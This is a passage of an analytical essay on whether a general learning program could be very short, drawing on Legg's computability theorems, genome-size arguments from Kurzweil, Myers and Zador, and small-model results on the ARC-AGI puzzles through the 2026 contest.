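For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and then always expects the last symbol to repeat, the very simple sequence 101010… makes every prediction wrong. In general, a program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and reversing each prediction, which takes only a few extra instructions. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence with complexity up to n bits, the sequence it fails on must have complexity above n bits, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least close to n bits.

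The theorem does not apply to Solomonoff induction or AIXI because they are not computable. A program that generates the sequence a predictor fails on has to run that predictor, and no program can run Solomonoff's. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg concludes that a universal predictor can't also be computable, so there is no universal prediction method in any practical sense. AIXItl is short and computable, but it only has to match agents within fixed limits of length and time.

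Under the theorem, a 10,000-line learner can't learn every sequence with a complexity much above 3.2 million bits, though a larger program might. A small core can still learn some of them. For example, a simple program can learn to predict endless repetitions of any string, however complex the string is.

Legg also showed that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth symbol, once n is large enough, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. By the 300th symbol, the limit of 2^n steps is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could in practice compute the sequences that require a complex predictor, so a small core loses little by failing to predict them.

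But Legg's short predictor is far too slow to use. A fast predictor is easier to defeat, because the program that outputs the opposite of its predictions is also fast. Every usable learner, whether it has 10,000 lines of code or 10 million, therefore fails on some sequences that are easy to compute. These failures could matter a lot against an opponent who has a copy of the learner, but they matter little for predicting the weather, which does not depend on the forecast.

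#### Proving that a predictor works

Legg's other main result is that, for any consistent set of mathematical axioms rich enough to express claims about what programs learn, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to that level. Suppose that such proofs existed for every complexity level n. A short program could go through all possible proofs, find one for a given n, and print the predictor it describes. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. For large n, the program would therefore be a description of the predictor much shorter than n bits, which the previous theorem rules out.

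Legg estimated that the limit is around 1,000 bits, or about three lines of code. He concluded that developing very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental. Narrower proofs remain possible, including his own about sequences that don't take too long to compute. But if someone writes a 10,000-line general learner, other people will have to judge its generality mostly by testing it.

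### Does the length depend on the language?

These lengths depend on the programming language. In a language where the single symbol "j" means "run the AGI program", an AGI program can be one symbol long. In the two-program example, a language with a short instruction for patterns that break off could make B shorter than A and reverse the prediction.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. If x has a complexity of K_V(x) in language V, then in language U

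K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for V written in U. The constant c doesn't depend on x, because the same interpreter works for every program. For very long strings, c becomes negligible compared with the total.

However, an AGI program is a single string, and the theorem does not limit c until someone chooses the two languages. Sterkenburg stresses that the difference for a given string can be "literally anything". Rathmanner and Hutter regard the extreme cases as a philosophical nuisance, since only a contrived language would have an AGI program built in. They assume that any two natural languages have short interpreters for each other, but admit that nobody has rigorously defined "natural" and that looking for the most natural language is circular.

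The reply partly succeeds for claims about lines of code. A basic interpreter for a simple language can take a few hundred lines, so switching between plain, general-purpose languages could easily turn 10,000 lines into 8,000 or 12,000, but not into ten million. The choice of language therefore matters much less than the choice of which libraries to count.

### Is there a free lunch?

Under the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, which seems to rule out general learners of any size. Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to predict the third. Each pair is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another, so any rule, from always predicting 0 to the most sophisticated method, is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings.

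This average treats every string as equally likely, and almost all strings are patternless. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. A world drawn from that distribution would be noise, and nobody could learn anything in it. The real world is highly structured, which is why compression programs work on photographs and text. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that when problems follow Solomonoff's weights, some algorithms do better than others, though perhaps only slightly.

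Sterkenburg accepts that the world has structure but doesn't think this is enough to justify a preference for simplicity. Such a preference depends on a measure of simplicity, and a real learner needs a measure that a computer can calculate. Every predictor favours simplicity by some such measure. Solomonoff's theory doesn't show whether a particular learner's preferences suit the problems it will face, which is the useful question.

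The no-free-lunch theorems allow a small core, but only if it contains assumptions that suit the world. Those assumptions might be short, such as "objects persist" or "nearby things affect each other". They might also be a long list of particulars accumulated through hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Hutter raises this possibility when he says that intelligence "could be something complicated".

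### What follows for 10,000 lines

Chess shows the difference between a short definition and a usable program. A program that plays perfectly can be very short, because it only has to follow every possible line of play to the end and choose the best move, but it would take far too long to choose even its first move. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was fast enough to play because it looked only some way ahead. It needed additional code and chess knowledge to evaluate the positions where it stopped.

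Hutter expects something similar for AI. He disagrees with researchers who think intelligence can't be condensed into a few formulas, because AIXI seems to him to do that. But he agrees that practical systems should start with special-purpose methods, probably many of them, to reduce computation. Nobody has calculated how many are necessary. A usable general learner might need 2,000 lines of code or 2 million, and every theorem above is consistent with either.

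Approaching Solomonoff's ideal also would not require AI systems to become as compact as its formula. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal, given a suitable choice of universal computer and limits. Both today's largest language model and a program that always predicts 0 would qualify.

Chollet's figure of 10,000 lines is therefore consistent with the theory but can't be derived from it. The theory provides even less support for a date of 2030. The only search time it gives is Levin's, which for a 10,000-line program is a number of years with more than 200,000 digits. People write programs of that length in months once they know what to write, but no theorem predicts when they will know that.

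## The argument from the size of the genome

The mathematics does not settle whether a usable general learner can be short, but people are an existing example of a general learner. A newborn can grow up to learn a language, a trade or quantum mechanics, and the inherited instructions for building that newborn fit in less than a gigabyte of DNA. John Carmack gave this as one of his main reasons for expecting the code to be short. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil went further and converted the genome's size into lines of code.

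### From DNA to megabytes

The argument runs as follows:

1. The genome specifies the brain that a baby is born with.
2. The genome holds at most about 775 MB.
3. Only part of the genome has a function.
4. Only some of the functional part concerns the brain.
5. So the innate machinery for learning fits in tens of megabytes.

The biologist PZ Myers quotes Kurzweil's version of the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil starts with about 800 million bytes and says that removing redundancy and applying lossless compression leaves about 50 million. He assigns half of that to the brain and converts those 25 million bytes into a million lines of code, at 25 bytes per line. In an earlier essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he gave a lower estimate of 23 million bytes for the useful information in the whole genome, which he noted was less than Microsoft Word.

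Kurzweil's compression step doesn't work as he describes it. According to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*, repetitive DNA makes up 53.9% of the complete human genome. Deleting every repeat would still leave 1.4 billion bases, or about 350 MB. To reach 50 MB, he would have to compress the rest sevenfold, but DNA without repeats hardly compresses.

He could have reached a similar number by counting only the DNA that has a function. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated how much does by comparing the genomes of different mammals. Insertions and deletions build up at random in DNA that has no function, so the lengths of the stretches between them follow a predictable pattern. Real genomes have more long stretches than this pattern predicts, presumably because natural selection removed mutations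 there. From this excess, Rands and colleagues estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is functional, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2%. That comes to about 64 MB before compression.

Other estimates are higher. The ENCODE consortium counted any DNA that showed biochemical activity in its tests and arrived at about 80%, or 620 MB. But proteins often attach to DNA without any consequence for the animal. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports that 88% of the 15.6 million binding sites in a later study showed no sign that evolution had preserved them. That later study compared 240 mammal species and estimated that at least 11.6% of the human genome is functional, or 83 MB, and the difference between this and 64 MB hardly matters here.

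The brain's share is much less certain, and Kurzweil's half looks like a guess. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the share that "concerns the brain" depends on the test:

| Test | Genes that pass | Share of 64 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Active in at least one of 190 brain structures | 84% | 54 MB |
| More active in the brain than elsewhere | 2,197 (11%) | 7 MB |
| At least five times as active in the brain | 571 (3%) | 2 MB |
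| Detected only in the brain | 97 (0.5%) | 0.3 MB |

The 84% comes from Negi and Guda (2017), in *Global gene expression profiling of healthy human brain*, and the 3% from Sjöstedt, Fagerberg and colleagues (2015), in *Defining the Human Brain Proteome Using Transcriptomics and Antibody-Based Profiling*. The other two counts are from *The brain section* of the Human Protein Atlas. The last column is based on the assumption that the rest of the functional DNA divides in the same proportions as the genes, which nobody has shown.

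The 0.3 MB would fit in 10,000 lines of code, but it isn't a sensible estimate, because no neuron could work with only the genes that other cells lack. The 54 MB is too high because it includes genes that keep any cell alive, which software doesn't need.

### Does the genome specify the brain?

Myers objected mainly to the first premise. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools, with some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact, so Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to derive a brain from his 25 MB. One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that comes to about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Its sequence alone doesn't reveal that it helps to regulate how cells multiply. Biologists discovered this by changing one protein at a time and measuring what happened to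 others.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding DNA. Myers (2010) quotes him in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* as saying that he was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Myers countered that the amount of information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts. He wrote that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

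The chip analogy is weaker than it looks, because programmers wrote the games and somebody installed them. If development adds information that is not in the genome, that information must also have a source.

One source is physics. A protein folds into shape without instructions, and Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that the genome doesn't need to encode any of the relevant physics and chemistry. But physical laws can be written down briefly, so they add little to the length of the description. The egg also supplies proteins and chemical marks on the DNA, but Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's genome directed their production.

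The genome specifies a kind of brain, but chance also shapes the details of each one. Myers observes that each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, has its own pattern of branches, which the genome doesn't specify. But if neither genes nor experience determine the pattern, a program can use random numbers to produce it. Kurzweil had made this point in his earlier essay, which described brain development as initial randomness followed by self-organisation.

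Kurzweil's bound therefore holds, but it applies to a description that only a living cell can read. A computer would need an interpreter for it. Interpreters that translate between programming languages are short, but this one would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo. Nobody has written such a program or knows how long it would be, and it would be too slow to be practical.

A programmer would sensibly skip the chemistry and program what the finished brain does. But then the length of the genome no longer limits the length of the code, because something that physics does in a cell without genetic instructions may take thousands of lines to reproduce. Kurzweil's reply doesn't address this part of the objection.

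Mitchell and Cheney's own account of the genome makes the conversion to lines of code look even more doubtful. They compare the genome to the compressed layer of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can compress pictures of horses, for example, into short lists of numbers and learn to produce new horse pictures from such lists. In their analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the list, and development turns it back into an animal. Each number in the list affects many features of the picture, and each feature depends on many numbers. Similarly, most traits depend on a great many genetic variants, and most variants affect several traits.

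This supports the idea that the genome is a very compressed description. But if most genes do many jobs, no separate half of the genome belongs to the brain. Programmers can usually say what a line of source code does, but generally not what a single number in an autoencoder's list does. Twenty-five megabytes of that kind of description could be harder to write than a much longer program made of parts that people understand.

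### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) starts from similar arithmetic but draws a very different conclusion. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 TB, which is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, has ample room for a complete list. The human genome must instead encode rules for wiring, a limit Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck".

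Patel suggested to Karpathy that evolution must have given people a learning algorithm, since the genome has no room for much knowledge, and Karpathy largely agreed. Zador thinks that the genome's rules for wiring the brain can carry a great deal of innate behaviour, and that most of what animals do doesn't come from clever learning. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He argues that animals learn quickly because they are born with brain circuits that suit what they have to learn. The single powerful, general algorithm that some researchers hope to find behind animal behaviour may therefore not exist.

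Zador also suggests that the bottleneck is useful, because a small genome favours general rules over special cases. He argues that human DNA could have been longer, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size. But most of the extra lungfish DNA is repeats, so the comparison mainly shows that a genome's raw size is a poor guide to the brain it builds.

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a small description could produce a network with innate abilities. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used two neural networks: a large one that performs a task, which they call the p-network, and a much smaller "genomic" one, the g-network. Their procedure was:

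1. Train the p-network on the task for a short time.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's weights. It receives a binary label for each of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the ones that the g-network generates.
4. Repeat, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits.

They then tested the p-network without any further training.

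| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Score with no further training | Normal network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on any of these. In the video game BeamRider, a p-network with 3.3 million weights kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated running animal also started well, but Shuvaev and colleagues highlighted only 4.9-fold compression for that task.

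Some of the compression is possible because the original networks have more weights than they need. Shuvaev and colleagues note that deleting 90% of a network's weights often reduces its accuracy only slightly. Their highest compression ratio is also far below the 600,000 that a human brain would need. They calculate that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger brains should compress better, but nobody has tested this at close to the scale of a brain.

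To the researchers' surprise, the compressed networks performed better at first on the photographs but then learned no faster than networks that started from random weights. This is the most important result for a learning core, because it means the g-network had stored knowledge of the task and not a better way of learning. The learning algorithm was ordinary gradient descent, which was not part of the g-network and was not counted in the compression figures. The experiment therefore supports Zador's claim that a small genome can produce innate skill, but it can't show how small a general learner could be.

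Compression sometimes helped a network move to a new task. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer of the photograph network to reading house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for an exact copy. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, and so did moving from handwritten digits to pictures of clothes. Early layers probably detect simple features, such as edges, that many kinds of picture share.

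### One learning algorithm or many

If the brain uses one learning algorithm everywhere, the genome has to specify it only once. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, repeats the same basic circuit throughout. On this view, one region handles vision and another handles speech mainly because they have different connections to the rest of the brain.

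The best-known evidence comes from Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT, who operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets reacted to light arriving by this route as something they saw. However, the cells formed a less orderly map than those in normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply through the rewired pathway. The auditory cortex can learn to process visual input, but it seems to lack something that the visual cortex has. The studies also swapped one sense for another, which is a much smaller change than turning visual cortex into a region for planning.

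In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes the broader claim that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless and becomes useful only through learning. This part includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth, and he thinks they account for innate behaviour. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away.

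Byrnes's theory can account for much of the evidence for innate specialisation. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's theory, describes a largely innate visual system in the brainstem that detects faces, motion and threats. That system could direct a young animal's attention to faces while the cortex learns to tell them apart. Zador also cites rat pups, whose brains begin to map space the first time they explore outside the nest. He regards the ability to make maps as innate and their content as learned. Byrnes could accept this, since he allows for an innate learning algorithm and an innate large-scale wiring plan.

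Finding a newborn that uses its cortex for a skill it hadn't learned would distinguish between the two views. This is difficult to test. Byrnes points out that by three months a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and it may have begun learning in the womb. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns even copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

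Even if Byrnes is right, the learner could be complicated. He says the cortex would count as learning from scratch even if it ran a different learning algorithm in each of 50,000 places. He doubts that it does, partly because people invented quantum mechanics, which would be hard to explain if the brain's learning rules were a patchwork suited to the ancestral environment. He accepts that the wiring plan may be complicated, since researchers have distinguished 180 areas of the cortex. But some of it may be unnecessary for general intelligence, because people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum.

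Some evidence suggests that most of the brain's inherited complexity lies outside the learner. Asterisk reports a 2023 study of mice which found that a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If human brains are similar, the cortex may need only a modest part of the 64 MB, although counting cell types is a very indirect way to estimate how many bytes it needs.

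Those older regions may still be essential to learning. In Byrnes's theory, they supply the reward signals that make a child attend to faces and voices, play, and explore. An AI developer can choose different rewards but would still have to write them, and it isn't obvious whether those rewards should count toward the size of the learning core.

### What childhood and culture add

The genome argument is about a newborn, but definitions of AGI compare machines with adults. A child who kept two bits of information from each waking second, at 16 waking hours a day, would accumulate about 95 MB by the age of 18, more than all the functional DNA contains. The real rate is unknown, but it would have to be very low for experience not to matter.

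Most of this is ordinary knowledge, which belongs in the knowledge store and doesn't make the core larger. But some of what children learn changes how they learn afterwards. The genome doesn't specify how to read, do arithmetic, take notes or run a controlled experiment, but each of these makes it easier to acquire new skills. People with much the same genes as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing. Mitchell and Cheney mention developmental systems theory, a school of thought in biology that treats culture as something people inherit alongside their DNA.

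An adult who learns an unfamiliar game in ten minutes is therefore using much more than the machinery present at birth. A program equivalent to that machinery would need something like a childhood before it could match the adult. Chollet's library could supply part of what a childhood teaches. The size of the genome doesn't limit Karpathy's billion parameters, because they belong to a network that has already been trained.

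### Tens of megabytes against 10,000 lines

Every reasonable estimate from the genome is much larger than the 0.4 MB that 10,000 lines of code take up at 40 bytes each.

| Estimate | Size | Multiple of 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Functional DNA, from 240 mammals | 83 MB | about 210 |
| Functional DNA, Rands and colleagues | 64 MB | 160 |
| The brain's share, Kurzweil | 25 MB | about 60 |
| Functional DNA that humans share with mice | 17 MB | about 40 |

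Kurzweil assumes shorter lines of code, so his estimate comes to a million lines, a hundred times Chollet's figure. The genome argument counts against the trillions of lines that Kurzweil was arguing about, but it doesn't rule out a million or two, which is far more than Carmack expected.

The shared DNA in the last row matters because Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses a fundamentally new principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he is right, much of the learning machinery may be in the 2.2% of the genome that has stayed functional in both species. But that figure is a rough guide, because functional DNA outside the protein-coding genes changes quickly. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of it has turned over in about 130 million years, so the two species may do the same job with different sequences.

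To fit in 10,000 lines, the learner would have to take up about 0.6% of the functional DNA. This is possible because the same DNA also has to build the rest of the body, and it is more plausible if the cortex repeats one circuit. But anyone who claims the learner fits in 10,000 lines needs separate evidence for that last hundredfold reduction.

The size of the genome also doesn't show how hard the description is to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's count, "countless quadrillions of individuals", which is why the evolutionary estimate in Cotra's 2020 forecast was her highest. Unlike evolution, AI researchers can study finished brains, don't need to build a body, and can use gradient descent. Shuvaev and colleagues used it to get results in hundreds of rounds rather than millions of generations, but their method copied what each network had learned straight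 back into its genome, which animals can't do.

Byrnes believes that the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple, but he thinks it could take five years or a hundred for anyone to understand it well enough to build one. In 2010 Kurzweil predicted that people would understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much biologists already knew, how much they still needed to know, or how fast they were learning it, none of which can be worked out from the size of the genome.

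## Experiments with very small models and programs

The theorems and the size of the genome both allow for a short general learner, but neither shows that one would work. A more direct test is to build a very small system and see what it can learn. Since 2025, several researchers have tried this on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which suit small systems because they require no language and almost no knowledge of the world.

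### Learning from a single puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random weights, learns from that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and then answers. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. A standard image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%.

The method applies the minimum description length principle to a puzzle with one grid missing:

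1. Draw a random array of numbers, z.
2. Have the network turn z into a full set of grids, including a guess at the missing one.
3. Add up the bits needed to specify z and the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the weights and the distribution of z so that the total shrinks.
5. Repeat 2,000 times, then read off the missing grid.

The missing grid doesn't count towards the description length, so the network fills it in with whatever rule described the other grids compactly. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After 50 steps the network's guesses placed the dividing lines correctly, and after 350 they had the right colours on each side. By the end, z encoded little more than the positions of the dividers and a table matching colours to directions.

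CompressARC has no library of past solutions, and it finds its answer by gradient descent, which ordinary program synthesis can't use. But Liao and Gu built some knowledge of the puzzles into the network, using the benchmark's training puzzles as a guide. They designed it so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours changes the answer in the same way, and they gave it special operations for shifting things by one cell or extending them in a line. The network fails on puzzles that need an operation it doesn't have. For example, it can continue a pattern for a short distance but not a long one.

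The bit count also leaves out the network's weights, which take up 152 KB at two bytes each, while eight of the largest possible grids take up about 3 KB. The method therefore favours a simple z rather than the shortest program in the strict sense.

A brute-force search through hand-written rules, with no learning, had already scored 40% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so much of a program's score can come from its designer's knowledge of the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, which leaves out puzzles that such a search could solve, ARC Prize reports a score of about 4% for CompressARC.

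### Small networks that run in loops

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues published in 2025, has 27 million parameters. It uses two small networks, one that updates often and one that updates rarely, based on the different rhythms of activity in the brain. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 15.8% for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

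ARC Prize then tested which parts of the design mattered. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that replacing an ordinary network with the two-speed arrangement raised the score only from 35.7% to 39%. Most of the benefit came from training the model to improve its own previous answer over several rounds, which raised the score from 19% to 39%. In another ARC Prize test, which Liao and Gu cite, the model trained only on the worked examples in the evaluation puzzles and still scored 31%. It was therefore learning mostly from the puzzles it had to solve, and gained only a little from the hundreds of others in the training set.

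Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung AI lab in Montreal, kept the repeated improvement and dropped most of the rest. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model is one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It works with three arrays of numbers: the question x, the current answer y, and a scratchpad z. The loop goes like this:

1. Start with the question and fixed initial values for the answer and scratchpad.
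2. Feed x, y and z into the network and replace z with the output. Do this six times.
3. Feed only y and z into the same network and replace y with the output. The absence of x tells the network to update the answer rather than the scratchpad.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 twice more. During training, only the last of these three rounds counts towards the gradient, which saves memory.
5. During training, turn y into a grid, compare it with the correct answer and adjust the weights.
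6. Keep y and z and return to step 2, for up to 16 passes in all. During training, the model also estimates whether its answer is already right, so that it can move on early.

A full run uses the network 336 times (16 × 3 × 7), which is like passing the question through 672 layers. The model therefore uses repetition in place of a larger model's extra parameters. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and it solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 such puzzles.

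Increasing the network from two layers to four, with about the same amount of computation, lowered its Sudoku score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network memorised its few training puzzles. If so, the best size for this model depends on the amount of training data, and a system that has to learn about the whole world might need to be far larger.

The figure of 7 million also leaves out the numbers the system learns for each puzzle. Training makes 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and shifting it, and every copy gets its own list of 512 adjustable numbers. For the 960 puzzles used with ARC-AGI-1, that comes to about 490 million numbers, or 70 times the 7 million figure. These numbers store what the system has learned about particular puzzles, so they belong in the knowledge store rather than the learning core. But the core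 can't work without them, and a new puzzle has no list until someone trains the system on its examples. Training took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merges the answer and the scratchpad into one array with a single update rule. A naive version got over 99% of its training Sudokus right but at most 57% of new ones. Making some parts of the array change slowly, reading the answer only from those parts, and varying the speeds a little during training raised the score on new Sudokus to about 92%. The model also reached 50% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The changes take only a few lines to write down, which fits Carmack's view that important ideas can be very short. Such ideas can still be hard to find, since Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried a single array and given it up.

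### An ordinary transformer, and no network at all

The loop may not be necessary either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model writes out its answers piece by piece, as a language model does. It matched the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It also trains on the worked examples in the evaluation puzzles. Vakde points out that the training set contains every concept the evaluation puzzles need, so the model never has to come up with a new one.

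In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that looks for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples, without using a neural network. It mutates and recombines candidates, keeps the ones that compress the examples best, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers to suggest where to look. It solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public set of ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle.

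| System | Parameters | What it learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle it is solving | 20% | About 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million, plus puzzle lists | Training puzzles and evaluation examples | 40.3% | 5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus puzzle lists | The same | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' version | The same | The same | 50% | 8.3% |
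| Vakde's transformer | "Small" | The same | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | None | The puzzle it is solving, with hand-written pattern-matchers | – | 13.3% |

AlexNot has the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the table, which gives some support to Chollet's preference for program search. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC had scored 24% by itself, but on a different set of puzzles, so it isn't clear how much AlexNot added. Developers can also study the public puzzles while writing their pattern-matchers. A second version of AlexNot recovers known equations in physics and biology from noisy measurements, so the approach works on more than coloured-grid puzzles.

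Most of the small networks in this table adjusted their weights using the evaluation puzzles' examples, while DeepSeek R1 answered with the weights it already had. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) recommends that comparisons of ARC systems report how new the tasks were and how much each solver adapted to them. Because the solvers differed in how much they adapted, the table is better evidence about the value of training during the test than about whether 7 million parameters can beat 671 billion.

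None of these networks is general. The Tiny Recursive Model that solves Sudokus can't do ARC puzzles, because Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle. The design that did best on Sudoku solved none of her mazes, so she had to change the architecture as well. Only the training procedure carries over from one kind of puzzle to the next, and it is inefficient by human standards. A person can learn the rules of Sudoku from a paragraph, whereas the model needed 1,000 solved puzzles and 1,000 shuffled copies of each.

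### The large systems of 2026

ARC Prize runs its annual contest without internet access, so entrants can't use GPT or Claude. Winners must publish their code. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best score on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 contest as 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

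Small systems improved too. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That would have beaten every entry in 2025, and it is more than four times the Tiny Recursive Model's score, though on different puzzles. The score of around 8% that tiny networks had reached on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier was therefore not a ceiling.

The leading entries for which details are available were much larger. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, about 2,300 times as many as the 76-million-parameter entry. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of the model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step reviews their answers. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 352 GB, too much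 for the contest's hardware, so Frieder removed some of its components and stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter.

Frieder concluded that the score came from many complementary choices, which sounds more like Minsky's diverse mechanisms than an elegant core. But much of that work went into fitting a large model onto a few graphics cards and making it run fast. It shows that winning a contest takes a lot of engineering, and probably would even if the underlying learning algorithm were simple.

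The commercial models score higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Scores on the games rose quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% after the benchmark came out in March.

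The same list shows that skill at one kind of puzzle can be a poor predictor of skill at another. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% and 78.1% on the two sets of grid puzzles but 5.8% on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the grids and 2.6% on the games. Both models did badly on the games even though the games rely on the same basic concepts as the grids, so a tiny network's score on the grids is weak evidence that it could learn anything else.

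Some of that gap may come from how ARC Prize ran the tests, because scores on the games depend heavily on the software around the model.

### One model, two scores

That software, called a harness, controls what the model retains from one turn to the next and which tools it can use. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the games with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories instead of dropping them.

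| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference with the standard harness but almost none with the adapter. Even with maximum reasoning, Astra did far worse on the standard harness than it did with a better memory and no extra reasoning. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

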